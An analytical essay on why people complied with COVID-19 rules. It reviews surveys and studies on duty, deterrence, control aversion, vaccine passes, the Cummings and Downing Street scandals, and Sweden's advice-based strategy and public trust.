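- D + p × F ≥ B

In a simple model, a person obeys a rule if their sense of duty, expressed in money, plus the expected fine (the chance of a fine times its size) is greater than what they gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a forbidden dinner with friends is worth €30 to someone whose sense of duty is worth €25. With a 1% chance of a €200 fine, duty and the expected fine total €27, so he goes. If the police raise the chance to 5%, the total is €35, and he stays at home. But if he resents the extra policing so much that his sense of duty drops to €15, the total is only €25, and he goes. Economists call this loss of willingness to obey crowding out.

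### Tests during the lockdowns

Murphy, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Morals, duty or risk?*, surveyed 1,595 Australians through Facebook five weeks after the country's restrictions began. Only 49.7% had gone the past week without meeting friends or relatives from outside their household, and only 42.8% had avoided shopping for things they didn't need. While 94.1% had never gone shopping with COVID-19 symptoms, most people presumably had no symptoms. People who saw a higher risk of a fine or of serious illness complied more, but believing that it was wrong to flout the rules and feeling a duty to obey the authorities were stronger predictors of compliance than either risk.

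However, duty is hard to measure separately from compliance. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply*, another Australian survey, measured duty by asking people how far it was everybody's duty to support the authorities by avoiding nine restricted activities. As with trust in government, complying may itself have strengthened people's sense of duty.

*Compliance with COVID-19 Mitigation Measures in the United States* (van Rooij et al., 2020) reports a survey of 570 people in 35 states on 3 April 2020. Moral support for the measures and social norms were both associated with compliance. The perceived risk of punishment was not, and people who feared the authorities complied less, perhaps because those who were breaking the rules had more to fear. Compliance was also related to people's ability to obey the rules, their self-control and their opportunities to break the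 rules.

In *Social distancing in America*, Reinders Folmer, Brownlee and colleagues used later surveys that covered a longer period. They found that adherence declined, partly because people's moral agreement with the rules, sense of threat, knowledge and perception of social norms changed. The surveys did not follow the same people over time.

In Britain, neither the risk of punishment nor the perceived legitimacy of the police and the law predicted how closely people said they followed the lockdown rules. There was some support for a different mechanism, in which people take the law as a sign of what their society expects of them. This can influence even people who have no opinion of the police.

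These surveys support the view that conscience and social expectations did more than the threat of a fine. They are weaker evidence for Tyler's theory, because duty and moral belief are late steps in its chain from fair procedure to compliance, and they can have other sources. People can feel bound to protect a frail neighbour without knowing or caring how ministers made the rule. It remains unknown how much compliance came from fair procedure itself rather than from fear of infection, social norms or the ability to stay at home, though the British result suggests that the share was small.

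### The objection about cause and effect

Researchers worried about the same gap long before the pandemic. In 2017, Nagin and Telep challenged the common view that research had shown that fair treatment by the police increases compliance and reduces crime. They return to that challenge in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). Most of that research uses surveys in which people who think the police are fair also say that they obey the law. But people who already respect the police may judge the same traffic stop more kindly, and people who rarely break the law meet the police on better terms.

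There was a similar, earlier dispute about the US Supreme Court. James Gibson argued in 1989 that perceptions of fair procedure did not influence compliance with unpopular rulings. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that they influenced it indirectly, by increasing the Court's legitimacy. Gibson questioned whether perceived fairness increased legitimacy or the reverse. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* re-examined the question with experimental data and judged that neither side had conclusive evidence.

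Defenders of the theory reply with newer experiments, some randomized, that support the links from how police treat people to perceived fairness and legitimacy. Nagin and Telep accept part of this, finding encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves the public's view of the police. But they expect only modest effects on compliance, and prefer to defend fair procedure as valuable in itself. A polite officer can make an unjust curfew easier to enforce, and *The limits of procedural justice* warns that tactics need moral scrutiny precisely because they help the police win compliance.

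### Whether enforcement reduces willingness

For *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, the economist Katrin Schmelz (2020) surveyed 4,799 Germans about five measures between 29 April and 8 May 2020, during lockdown. She asked how far they would agree to follow each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and how far if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

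Compulsion reduced support most for the contact-tracing app. If the app was voluntary, 36% fully agreed to use it, but only 18% did if it was compulsory, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22% to 41%. Average support for vaccination and for limiting contacts was also lower under compulsion. Average support for masks and travel limits did not change, because compulsion raised support among about as many people as it lowered it. An app or an injection intrudes on a person's phone or body, whereas a mask mainly protects others, and people may be more willing to wear one when everyone else has to.

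Schmelz uses the term "control aversion" for a negative reaction to compulsion. It was stronger on all five measures among people who distrusted the government, which suggests that a distrusted government gains the least from enforcement. It was also stronger among people who trusted their fellow citizens, perhaps because they thought compulsion insulted those who would have cooperated anyway. Older people from the former East Germany, who had grown up with compulsory vaccination and travel restrictions, minded compulsion less than West Germans of the same age on every measure except masks.

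The questions were about agreement, so they measured D but not p × F. Someone can resent a compulsory vaccine and still get vaccinated.

That resentment grew during 2020. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,653 of the same Germans again that autumn. Full support for compulsory vaccination had dropped from 44% to 28%, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold, while about two thirds still supported voluntary vaccination. Average trust in public institutions remained high, so a general loss of trust can't explain the drop. Support did fall further among people whose own trust had fallen, but the effect of trust estimated from changes within the same person was less than a third of the effect estimated by comparing different people. Wright and colleagues found a similar gap between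 the two estimates for British lockdown rules.

*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) followed 2,018 people through three survey rounds, the third in May 2021. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination in every round, but 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination in every round. Three quarters of the people who always opposed compulsory vaccination had been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily in at least one round. An early mandate might therefore have turned hesitant people into firm opponents.

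A later mandate would have turned fewer people against vaccination. By May 2021, 13.3% of German adults were undecided about voluntary vaccination. Under a mandate, about half of them would have stayed undecided, and the rest would have split almost evenly between willing and opposed.

### Vaccine passes and mandates

France announced on 12 July 2021 that people would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter many public places. Italy and Germany followed within a month. These passes made life without the vaccine inconvenient but did not force anyone to have it.

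To estimate the effect, Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, projected what would have happened without passes. They used a model of how new products spread, which in simplified form is:

- New first doses = (a + b × V) × (1 − V)

In the model, unvaccinated people get a first dose either of their own accord or by imitating those who have already had one. The model's estimate of French uptake by the end of 2021 without the passes was 65.2%, and actual uptake was 78.2%. The difference of 13 percentage points is the estimated effect of the passes, equivalent to more than a quarter of the people who had not had a dose on the day the passes were announced.

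*COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake* (Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also found large gains in the three countries. The table adds an estimate by Mills and Rüttenauer, which Oliu-Barton and colleagues report in the same units.

| Estimated gain in first doses, in percentage points of the population | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliu-Barton and colleagues, to the end of 2021 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
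| Karaivanov and colleagues, to 31 October 2021 | 8 | 4.7 | 12.1 |
| Mills and Rüttenauer, to 40 days after passes took effect | 12.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The first method assumes that nothing else disturbed the trend, but the Delta variant was spreading that summer. Oliu-Barton and colleagues also compared each country with countries without passes, where Delta was spreading too, and got similar results up to the end of September. The German effect is the least certain, and the uncertainty range for Mills and Rüttenauer's estimate includes zero.

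In Canada, Karaivanov and colleagues credit provincial proof-of-vaccination rules with raising vaccine uptake by up to 5 percentage points. Hitoshi Shigeoka, one of the researchers, told the University of Tokyo that he was surprised how much the announcement alone raised uptake. People may have wanted to avoid an expected penalty, or taken the announcement as a sign of how important vaccination was.

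Stricter mandates seem to have raised staff vaccination more in American nursing homes. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* reviews a study by McGarry and others, which found that state mandates raised staff vaccination by 5.4 percentage points where workers had no alternative and by 2.2 where they could take regular tests instead, though the ranges for the two estimates overlap. Austria announced a mandate for the general population. According to *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, daily doses there kept declining, and the government withdrew the mandate as society became more polarized over it.

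The passes worked despite the control aversion in the German surveys, partly because of the kind of act they required. Getting vaccinated takes a few minutes and leaves a record that a waiter can check, and the vaccine protects just as well if the person was reluctant. Keeping away from friends takes a new decision every evening, mostly where officials can't see it. A government that has lost people's trust can still get them to do something quick and easy to check by making refusal inconvenient, but it has far fewer ways to get them to do something repeatedly in private.

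Coercion might still reduce voluntary compliance later. Rains and Richards reported that, after adjusting for COVID-19 vaccination rates, American states with COVID-19 vaccine mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned vaccine requirements. Fitzgerald (2024) objects in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* that a mandate can itself raise the COVID-19 vaccination rate. A state that needed a mandate to reach 70% probably had more hesitant residents than a state that reached 70% without one, and hesitant people also skip flu shots. When Fitzgerald removed the adjustment, uptake was higher in the mandate states. He doesn't regard either result as evidence of what mandates cause.

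Stronger evidence of a backlash comes from the opposite policy, banning proof-of-vaccination requirements. In *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026) studied 21 states that introduced such bans in 2021, comparing counties on either side of state borders. Where governors imposed the ban by executive order, weekly first doses rose by about 38% to 44% more than in the neighbouring counties over the next eight weeks. The increase was concentrated in places with more Trump voters and more vaccine hesitancy, as one would expect if people had been resisting pressure. But the 21 bans taken together had no detectable effect, and neither did the bans that legislatures passed, which should also have raised vaccination if freedom from pressure was the cause.

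### An urgent rule with no time to consult

Suppose a health minister learns at six on a Friday evening that a dangerous new variant is spreading through a city's bars. She can close them at midnight or let the variant keep spreading there over the weekend. Properly consulting the owners would take a week.

It is too late to consult the owners before the decision, beyond a phone call or two to their association. She can still hear them on Monday, let them apply for exemptions and have the order lapse after 14 days unless parliament renews it. None of this will recover their Saturday takings. Hearing the owners is worthwhile only if what they say can change the order, and people will soon notice if it can't.

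A crisis order can still be fully neutral, but haste makes it easier to treat similar businesses differently. If officials close bars but forget restaurants that serve the same drinks until the same hour, bar owners will suspect that the restaurant owners had better connections. The order also has to apply to the bar in the parliament building and to the people who wrote it. Police can show respect in almost no time by explaining the rule and giving a warning before they fine anyone.

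A minister who closes bars can show that her motives are trustworthy by publishing the expert advice that same night, admitting what she doesn't know and saying what would lead her to reopen them. Schmelz and Bowles expect less resistance to a mandate when people are convinced that the danger is serious and that the measure works. They also cite experiments in which people minded control less once they understood its purpose.

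The order also has to be easy to understand. In *Lockdown Laws*, Bennett, Duffy and Kelly tried to count Australia's lockdowns and measure their length, and found even that difficult because the rules were so complex. A bar owner who cannot tell whether the rule applies to her terrace can neither obey it reliably nor judge whether it is fair.

Police can check from the street whether bars are shut on a Saturday night, but not whether the customers have moved to someone's home.

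## Officials who broke their own rules

When Britain's first lockdown began on 23 March 2020, the government told people to stay at home except for a few purposes, such as buying necessities or exercising once a day. On 27 March, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, drove about 260 miles from London to his family's estate in Durham with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. On 12 April, the family made a 60-mile round trip to the town of Barnard Castle.

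The Guardian and the Daily Mirror broke the story on 22 May. Three days later Cummings defended himself at a press conference in the Downing Street garden. Johnson kept him in his job, and on 27 May told a committee of MPs that people with exceptional childcare problems could vary their arrangements. In *Lockdown*, the philosopher Paul Faulkner (2021) reports more than 1.2 million signatures on a petition to sack Cummings and over 180,000 emails of complaint to MPs.

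### The fall in confidence

University College London was already surveying people about the pandemic when the story broke. *The Cummings effect*, a letter in The Lancet (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), analysed 220,755 of these surveys, completed by 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June 2020. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence in the government to handle the pandemic. People in England rated the central government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments.

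In England, confidence in the Covid-19 response began to fall on 22 May and fell fastest around 25 May, when Google searches for Dominic Cummings peaked. It dropped by 0.4 points between 21 and 25 May, according to City A.M.'s *Dominic Cummings’ lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*. Scotland and Wales had no similar drop in the next three weeks. People also did not lose confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine. By 17 June, nearly four weeks after the story of the trip broke, confidence in the response had not recovered in England.

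The comparison rules out causes that affected all of Britain, such as bad news about the virus, and the timing closely fits the affair. It is less clear why confidence stayed low. Johnson's announcement on 10 May that England would begin to reopen had already reduced confidence there, and he announced a further relaxation on 28 May. Some people who still lacked confidence in June may have thought he was reopening too fast. The sociologist Robert Dingwall, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, suggested that the affair may have been a "last straw" after earlier breaches by other public figures.

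Cummings was a political adviser, and the damage from his trip also does not seem to have spread to scientists or the health service. *We asked people if they were breaking lockdown rules before and after*, published in The Conversation, reports that public trust in scientific experts and the health service remained very high in surveys taken before and after the story.

### Behavior after the story broke

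The Lancet letter provides much less evidence about behavior. Adherence to the guidelines was already falling gradually before 22 May, and over the next three weeks the gap between England and the other two nations grew. Fancourt and colleagues treat this as a reason for concern, but the rules in England had also changed. People there could exercise outdoors as often as they liked from 13 May and meet in groups of six from 1 June, while the Scottish and Welsh governments had called the English reopening premature. Anyone who heard that the country was reopening might have become less careful for that reason, regardless of what Cummings did.

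Other studies found the same earlier trend. *Anonymised and aggregated crowd level mobility data from mobile phones* shows that trips in the UK rose from the beginning of April. According to *Compliance with the first UK covid-19 lockdown and the compounding effects*, non-compliance rose from late March to mid-May, along with the temperature, and jumped when Johnson announced his reopening plan.

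The loss of confidence probably did not change behavior much by itself. In Wright and colleagues' panel of British adults over the same months, changes in a person's confidence in the government had only a tiny effect on the compliance they later reported.

Phone data show people moving about more. Calcea (2020), in *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?*, reported that requests for driving directions on Apple Maps rose from about 55% of their pre-pandemic level on 13 May to 72% on 22 May, the day the Cummings story appeared, and then kept rising. Visits to parks rose from 106% of normal on 13 May to 236% on 25 May. But 25 May was a bank holiday during some of the hottest weather of the year, and going to the park was legal. Visits to workplaces, grocery shops and stations, which would be better evidence of people ignoring the lockdown, had increased only slightly.

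The before-and-after survey in The Conversation asked about rule-breaking directly. On 19 May, 4.2% of about 1,000 people said they had broken the rules because they disagreed with them. On 27 May, 9% of a further 200 people said so. That 9% is 18 people, and sampling error alone means the true rise could be anywhere from about half a point to 9 points. The researchers acknowledge that people may have become more willing to admit old breaches rather than committed new ones.

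### Cynicism and anger

A panel of just over 1,000 people in ten English, Scottish and Welsh cities provides better evidence on people's reasons. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed them for the third time on 2–4 June. Nearly all had heard of the affair, and of those, 84% thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68% said they felt angry. Yet at least 90% said they often or very often kept two metres away from friends, neighbours, other shoppers and people they met on walks. About 80% said they would probably isolate if a contact tracer asked them to.

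People complied more if they thought their neighbours would disapprove of lapses, feared catching the virus, or saw the law as making clear what everyone should do. They complied less if they thought it was acceptable to bend the rules when they needed to, and this belief predicted compliance at least as strongly as any of the other factors. Only 16% held it, but it was closely linked to a belief held by 84%, that people in power bend the rules when they need to. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the affair seems to have made people more cynical, but the increase is an inference because they give no earlier answers to these questions.

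By contrast, people who were angry about Cummings complied more with social distancing and were less likely to think they could bend the rules themselves. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Cummings may have become an example of how not to behave. Compliance could also have caused the anger, since a man who missed his father's funeral to obey the rules had more reason than most to be angry. Similarly, people who were already bending the rules had a motive to believe that everyone in power did too.

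If both associations are at least partly causal, their effects could cancel out. Suppose 16 cynics in a group of 100 people each reduce their compliance by 8 points, while 68 angry people each raise theirs by 2. Average compliance would hardly change, even though the least careful people had become much less careful.

Confidence in the government can also fall without affecting the reasons most people have for complying. For example, a woman who lost all trust in Downing Street on 25 May might still have complied to protect a mother with bad lungs, or because her neighbours would see a party in her garden.

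Faulkner is more pessimistic and compares a lockdown to an experiment called the public goods game. Four players get £20 each and can put any of it into a common pot. Every player then receives 40p for each pound in the pot, including players who put in nothing. If all four put in everything, each ends up with £32. If one keeps his £20, he ends up with £44 and the other three with £24, which is still more than the £20 they started with. If two keep their money, the contributors get only £16.

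Most people cooperate when they expect others to, and many will pay to punish those who don't. Faulkner argues that the government weakened both the self-interested and the moral reasons to comply by refusing to punish Cummings. In the ten-city panel, however, 61% of respondents already thought people in their own community bent the rules when they needed to, and reported compliance was still very high. This gives some reason to doubt that cooperation was so fragile.

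### Parties that came to light a year later

During the restrictions of 2020, staff at 10 Downing Street held social events that broke the regulations. Newspapers first reported them in November 2021. The police later referred 126 cases for fines, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. Johnson and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, each confirmed receiving a fine for an event on 19 June 2020. Helen MacNamara, a senior official, told the Inquiry that she would struggle to name a day when everyone in the building had followed the rules properly.

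The Downing Street parties cannot have affected compliance in 2020, because the public did not yet know about them. The news broke as the Omicron variant was spreading and the government was bringing back some restrictions. For *Few trust the Prime Minister to make the right decisions*, YouGov asked Britons in December 2021 whether they would obey a rule against mixing with other households. 46% said they were likely to obey and 46% said they were unlikely to. When those unlikely to obey explained why in their own words, 21% mentioned rule-breaking in Downing Street, 17% said they wanted to see family or friends, and 15% said they were fed up with restrictions. That 21% amounts to about 10% of all Britons.

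The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites a poll about a hypothetical rule as a self-reported reduction in people's intention to follow rules. But one such poll cannot show a reduction, and people who say they would defy a rule may obey it once it is imposed. The poll is more useful as evidence of who lost the public's confidence. It found that 70% of Britons had little or no confidence in Johnson, up 10 points since July, while 59% had confidence in the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty.

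*Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* (Weinberg, 2022) comes closer to linking lost trust with behavior. Weinberg surveyed the same people in April 2020 and again on 10–13 December 2021, and found that their trust in MPs had fallen by 13%. It fell by 19% among people who were thinking of the prime minister when they answered, and hardly at all among those thinking of their local MP. Trust in the government fell by 16% among both Conservative and opposition voters, although experts in OPB's *‘Do as I say’* (2020) said that people tend to excuse a leader they agree with.

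Unvaccinated people had lost almost twice as much trust as vaccinated people. People who had lost more trust were also less likely to wear a mask whenever the rules required it. But the first survey took place during the early rally in support, and only about one participant in ten was unvaccinated. The scandals were a small part of the events of those twenty months, and people who disliked the vaccine may have lost trust in the government because it kept urging them to get it.

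### Trust, danger and excuses

An official's breach could reduce compliance by making people trust the government less and so take less notice of its advice. It could also suggest that the danger is small, since an adviser with access to the best scientific evidence did not seem afraid. Or it could give people an excuse to do what they already wanted.

There is strong evidence that trust fell, at least for the Cummings affair, but only weak evidence that this loss of trust changed behavior. That weaker evidence is mainly the widening gap in adherence between England and the other nations, and Weinberg's comparison of people who lost more trust with people who lost less.

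None of these surveys reports whether people feared the virus less after hearing about Cummings. His trip was a confusing signal of how dangerous he thought the virus was, because he justified it by his wife's illness and the need for childcare, which suggests that he took the disease seriously. If the trip had made the virus seem less dangerous, it should also have affected people in Scotland and Wales, who faced the same virus and could read the same news. So if the affair did widen the gap in adherence, it is unlikely to have done so by persuading people that the danger was small. A crowded party in Downing Street would have been a clearer signal if the public had heard about it that night, but news of it in December 2021 revealed little about the danger of Omicron.

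People's own explanations mostly fit the idea of an excuse. In a YouGov survey from around the time of the affair, which Calcea also reports, one in five people said they had started breaking the rules more often, and about a third of those who had broken them mentioned Cummings as a reason. These answers probably overstate his influence. Someone who was going to visit her sister anyway might well name Cummings because his conduct sounds like a better reason than boredom. But an excuse can still reduce compliance if it persuades someone who was undecided to break the rules, or makes neighbours feel foolish about objecting.

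### Whether punishment limits the damage

Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, twice travelled to a second home while the public had to stay at home. She resigned on 5 April 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Dingwall doubted that her case had the same effect on trust as Cummings's, partly because the response was decisive and partly because the case was clearly a one-off. This is plausible, and it fits procedural justice theory, in which people look for rules that apply equally to everyone. But the data in the Lancet letter begin nearly three weeks after Calderwood resigned, so they cannot show whether Scottish confidence fell and then recovered.

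The case of Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist, is a slightly better test. He resigned from the advisory group SAGE in May 2020 after the media reported that a woman he was seeing had visited his home during lockdown. The survey was running at the time, and Fancourt and colleagues mention no resulting fall in confidence. However, he was an academic who advised the government, so people had less reason to blame ministers for what he did.

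Canadian politicians took tropical holidays while the public was told that everyone was in it together. Alberta's premier, Jason Kenney, at first made excuses for his colleagues, while other party leaders immediately punished theirs. The Canadian Healthcare Network reports that public outrage deepened after Kenney's response, but it offers no polling to compare Alberta with other provinces.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that breaches by officials reduced public confidence and significantly increased the risk that people would not follow the rules, especially when leaders failed to act quickly. The cases fit that view, but they differ in too many other ways to show how much a quick resignation helps. Johnson's fine can't show the effect of quick punishment, because it came long after the event and after he had denied that anyone broke the rules.

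Leaving an official in place can also do damage within a government. Northern Ireland's deputy first minister, Michelle O'Neill, kept her post after attending a large funeral in June 2020. The first minister, Arlene Foster, then refused to hold joint press conferences with her, and the health department had to brief the public alone.

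## Sweden's voluntary strategy

Officials handled much of Sweden's public communication during the pandemic. From March 2020, the Public Health Agency, the National Board of Health and Welfare, and the Civil Contingencies Agency ran the regular press conferences. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist at the Public Health Agency, became the best-known representative of a policy that relied on advice and left most of public life open.

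Sweden is a difficult test case for the claim that expert-led crisis management erodes public support, because it relied unusually heavily on experts and used unusually little coercion. It should have lost more trust than its neighbours if people resent rule by experts, but less if they mainly resent coercion, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

### The law and the Public Health Agency

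Swedish agencies have some autonomy from ministers. Twenty-one elected regions run health care and disease control, and 290 municipalities run care for older people. The Coronavirus Commission (2022), the official inquiry into Sweden's response, found that ministers cited this system when explaining their relationship with the Public Health Agency. The commission did not accept this as an excuse, because the government can control its agencies quite closely if it wants to.

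The law was a more serious obstacle to a lockdown. The Communicable Diseases Act required measures to be proportionate and based on science and "proven experience", which no one yet had with the new virus. In spring 2020 the government obtained wider powers through a temporary law, but judged it difficult to use. In August it began work on a replacement, the Pandemic Act, which came into force only in January 2021. Even if the government had wanted a general lockdown, it would have had little legal basis for one during most of the pandemic's first year.

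The government did impose some bans. From 29 March 2020, it limited public gatherings to 50 people. In late autumn, it lowered the limit to eight and restricted alcohol sales in restaurants. For a time, relatives could not visit care homes. Upper secondary schools and universities switched to distance learning, but preschools, schools for younger children, shops and restaurants stayed open.

Most of the rest was advice, and much of it was vague. The agency told people to keep a distance from one another but did not at first say how far. Before Easter it asked them to "think about whether your trip is necessary", which people could do sincerely and still travel.

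The agency's formal role was to advise the government, but according to the Commission, it led the response until at least November 2020, and ministers issued the regulations it asked for with hardly any delay. Its role was thus somewhere between that of the Federal Reserve, which made decisions, and that of Britain's SAGE, which gave advice. The agency's director-general, Johan Carlson, was formally responsible for its assessments, rather than Tegnell.

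### What people did without orders

The Coronavirus Commission's *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021) reports that phone data show a rapid fall in movement in March 2020, which began before the agency called on people to work from home and avoid unnecessary travel. The initial fall therefore cannot have been a response to that advice. People had seen the news from northern Italy, where many Swedes had just been skiing, and some employers presumably sent staff home on their own initiative.

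Denmark, Norway and Finland brought in stricter measures almost immediately. Danish and Swedish distancing measures covered similar activities, but Denmark relied more on closures. Bargain and Aminjonov's European phone data give a rough idea of how much such closures might have reduced movement. A neighbour with rules 20 points stricter than Sweden's on their 100-point scale would be expected to have cut movement by about 10 points more. The true effect of the rules may be smaller, since governments tightened them when infections were rising, which may itself have kept people at home.

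Falk and Andersson (2021) found that more Swedes had little confidence than had a lot of confidence in how individual citizens were handling the pandemic. The Public Health Agency ranked highest on the same question. A strategy based on personal responsibility apparently didn't require everyone to believe that others were being responsible.

### Deaths and schooling

In spring 2020 Sweden at times had one of the highest death rates in Europe. The virus got into many care homes. Some residents never had a doctor assess their needs, some did not receive hospital treatment that could have helped them, and many died alone. In its first report, quoted in The Local's *What's the coronavirus commission?*, the Commission blamed the general spread of the virus and "structural shortcomings that have been well-known for a long time". Staff had largely been left to cope on their own. So the voluntary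 strategy was only part of the cause. It was based on the assumption that Sweden could shield older people while the virus spread among everyone else, which the Commission later called more of a hope than a plan.

Sweden had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021 combined. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what would be expected in normal times, and it depends on how statisticians calculate the expected number. Some use the average of the previous five years, while others extend the trend over those years. For example, if a country's annual deaths fell steadily from 100,000 to 92,000 over five years and then rose to 97,000, the average would give 96,000 expected deaths and an excess of 1,000, while extending the trend would give 90,000 expected deaths and an excess of 7,000. The choice of method alone can change how countries rank, so "among the lowest"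 is a safer description of Sweden than an exact rank.

Counts of COVID-19 deaths avoid this problem, but they depend on the counting method. By early 2022, Sweden had recorded just over 15,000 deaths for which a doctor had named the disease as the underlying cause. The Public Health Agency's faster method gave 16,441, but that figure could include infected people who had died of something else.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Sweden did well against Europe as a whole, but Denmark, Norway and Finland, which resemble it most, had far lower death rates in the first year. A country can have very many deaths in the first spring and still compare well over two years if its later waves are milder than those elsewhere. Also, some of the frail people who died in April 2020 would otherwise have died in 2021, which lowers the later figures without preventing any deaths.

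The Commission thought Sweden had struck the right balance by keeping schools open for younger children, who received the teaching they needed, and moving older students to distance learning. It also called for research on how distance learning had affected students' knowledge and prospects.

### The Commission's verdict

The Commission thought it fundamentally correct to rely on advice that people would follow voluntarily, because Swedes kept more of their freedom than people in many other countries. It doubted that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary, since many countries that used them had done worse than Sweden. But it concluded that the measures in February and March 2020 were too few and came too late.

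In its view, people returning from winter holidays at the end of February should have stayed at home for a week, and Sweden should have temporarily closed places such as restaurants, shopping centres and swimming pools in mid-March. It also thought the agency should have recommended masks indoors and on public transport as soon as there were enough of them. Large-scale testing did not start until the first wave was over, partly because regions and the government were arguing about who should pay.

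The Commission's criticism of the government is the most relevant to expert rule. Until late autumn, ministers accepted the agency's assessments largely without question, and those assessments ultimately depended on one person. The agency appointed an outside reference group only on 17 April 2020, after it had settled its approach. The Commission would have liked both the agency and the government to hear more outside experts, including critics. It also objected in principle to the government's reliance on the agency, because citizens can hold a government to account but not an agency. According to The Local, the health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected the criticism that the government had relied too much on the agency.

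The same government acted on the economy before it had good evidence. It announced its first extra budget on 11 March and followed it with several more, accepting that some money would go to the wrong people. It used only half of the more than 300 billion kronor set aside for pandemic measures in 2020. On the virus, however, ministers waited for an agency that was itself waiting for evidence. Sweden's slow start cannot be blamed on experts as such, since the central bank, which is also run by experts, moved as fast as the finance ministry.

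### How trust changed

Trust rose in Sweden without a lockdown. In an online panel, 7,206 people rated their trust in government authorities shortly before the virus began to spread widely in Sweden and again in early April 2020. Their average rating rose by about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Their trust in other people rose by about 1 point.

The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has surveyed Swedes every year since 1986. The table, based on its *Svenska förtroendetrender 1986–2025* (2026), shows the share with very or fairly high trust.

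| Institution | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 34% | 43% | 43% | 46% | 32% | 37% |
| Parliament | 31% | 43% | 40% | 42% | 38% | 40% |
| Health care | 67% | 78% | 79% | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| Universities | 60% | 62% | 63% | 64% | 61% | 63% |

By 2025 all four were above their 2019 level. However, trust in politicians was low in 2019. Trust in the government was 2 points lower in 2025 than in 2018, and trust in parliament was 3 points higher. The large drop in trust in the government came in 2023, after a right-wing government had replaced the Social Democrats, who managed the pandemic. The published figures for the government are identical in every answer category in 2020 and 2021, so the figures for one of those years may be a copying error.

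Eurofound's *Trust in national government has declined in Sweden throughout the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) shows less stable trust. In the EU agency's online survey, trust in the Swedish government fell from 6.4 out of 10 in April 2020 to 5.5 that summer and 5.1 in early 2021.

Andersson (2021), in *Myndighetsförtroende under coronapandemin*, reports that 81% of Swedes had high trust in the Public Health Agency in spring 2020, 73% that autumn and 65% in spring 2021. The SOM Institute asked how well the agency did its job, which is closer to measuring specific support. Holmberg and Weissenbilder (2026), in *Kvalitet i offentlig verksamhet*, report that 72% said it did well in 2020, 68% in 2021 and 63% in 2022. Neither series has a reading from before the pandemic, so the decline could be an initial rally in support wearing off.

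Earlier survey results exist for the other two agencies at the press conferences. The share who thought the National Board of Health and Welfare did its job well rose from 22% in 2019 to 34% in 2020, then fell to 20% in 2023, below the 24% who thought it did badly. For the Civil Contingencies Agency, the share who thought it did well was 24% in 2017 and 32% in 2023, though by then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given Swedes another reason to think about the agency. Scientists remained widely trusted. Public & Science Sweden's *Evidence-informed policy important to Swedish voters* (2026) reports that 87% have high confidence in university researchers.

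Trust fell much more on the right than on the left. Among people clearly on the left, trust in the Public Health Agency fell from 89% to 82% in the year to spring 2021. Among people clearly on the right, it fell from 74% to 40%, and among supporters of the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing populist party, from 57% to 29%. Some of this difference was due to hostility to a Social Democratic government. Holmberg and Weissenbilder found that right-leaning people rated public agencies in general less favorably than left-leaning people did from 2016 on, and that this gap almost vanished after the change of government in 2022. But the gap for the Public Health Agency was much wider than the usual gap for public agencies.

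### Whether voluntary policy preserved trust

Swedes trusted their government less than Danes did during the pandemic, even though Sweden relied less on coercion. Nielsen and Lindvall (2021), in *Trust in government in Sweden and Denmark during the COVID-19 epidemic*, found in surveys from March to June 2020 that Danes had more trust in both their government and their health authorities. Opinion also divided along ideological lines from the start in Sweden, but only later in Denmark. By early 2021, trust in the Danish government was 7 out of 10, nearly two points above the Swedish figure, according to Eurofound's *Denmark only EU country where trust in national government increased since summer* (2021).

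| Trust in national government, out of 10 | Summer 2020 | Early 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Sweden | 5.5 | 5.1 | −0.4 |
| EU average | 4.6 | 3.9 | −0.7 |

Sweden lost less trust than the average EU country, and most EU countries used more coercion. Its voluntary approach may have helped, but Denmark's government imposed extensive closures and still gained trust.

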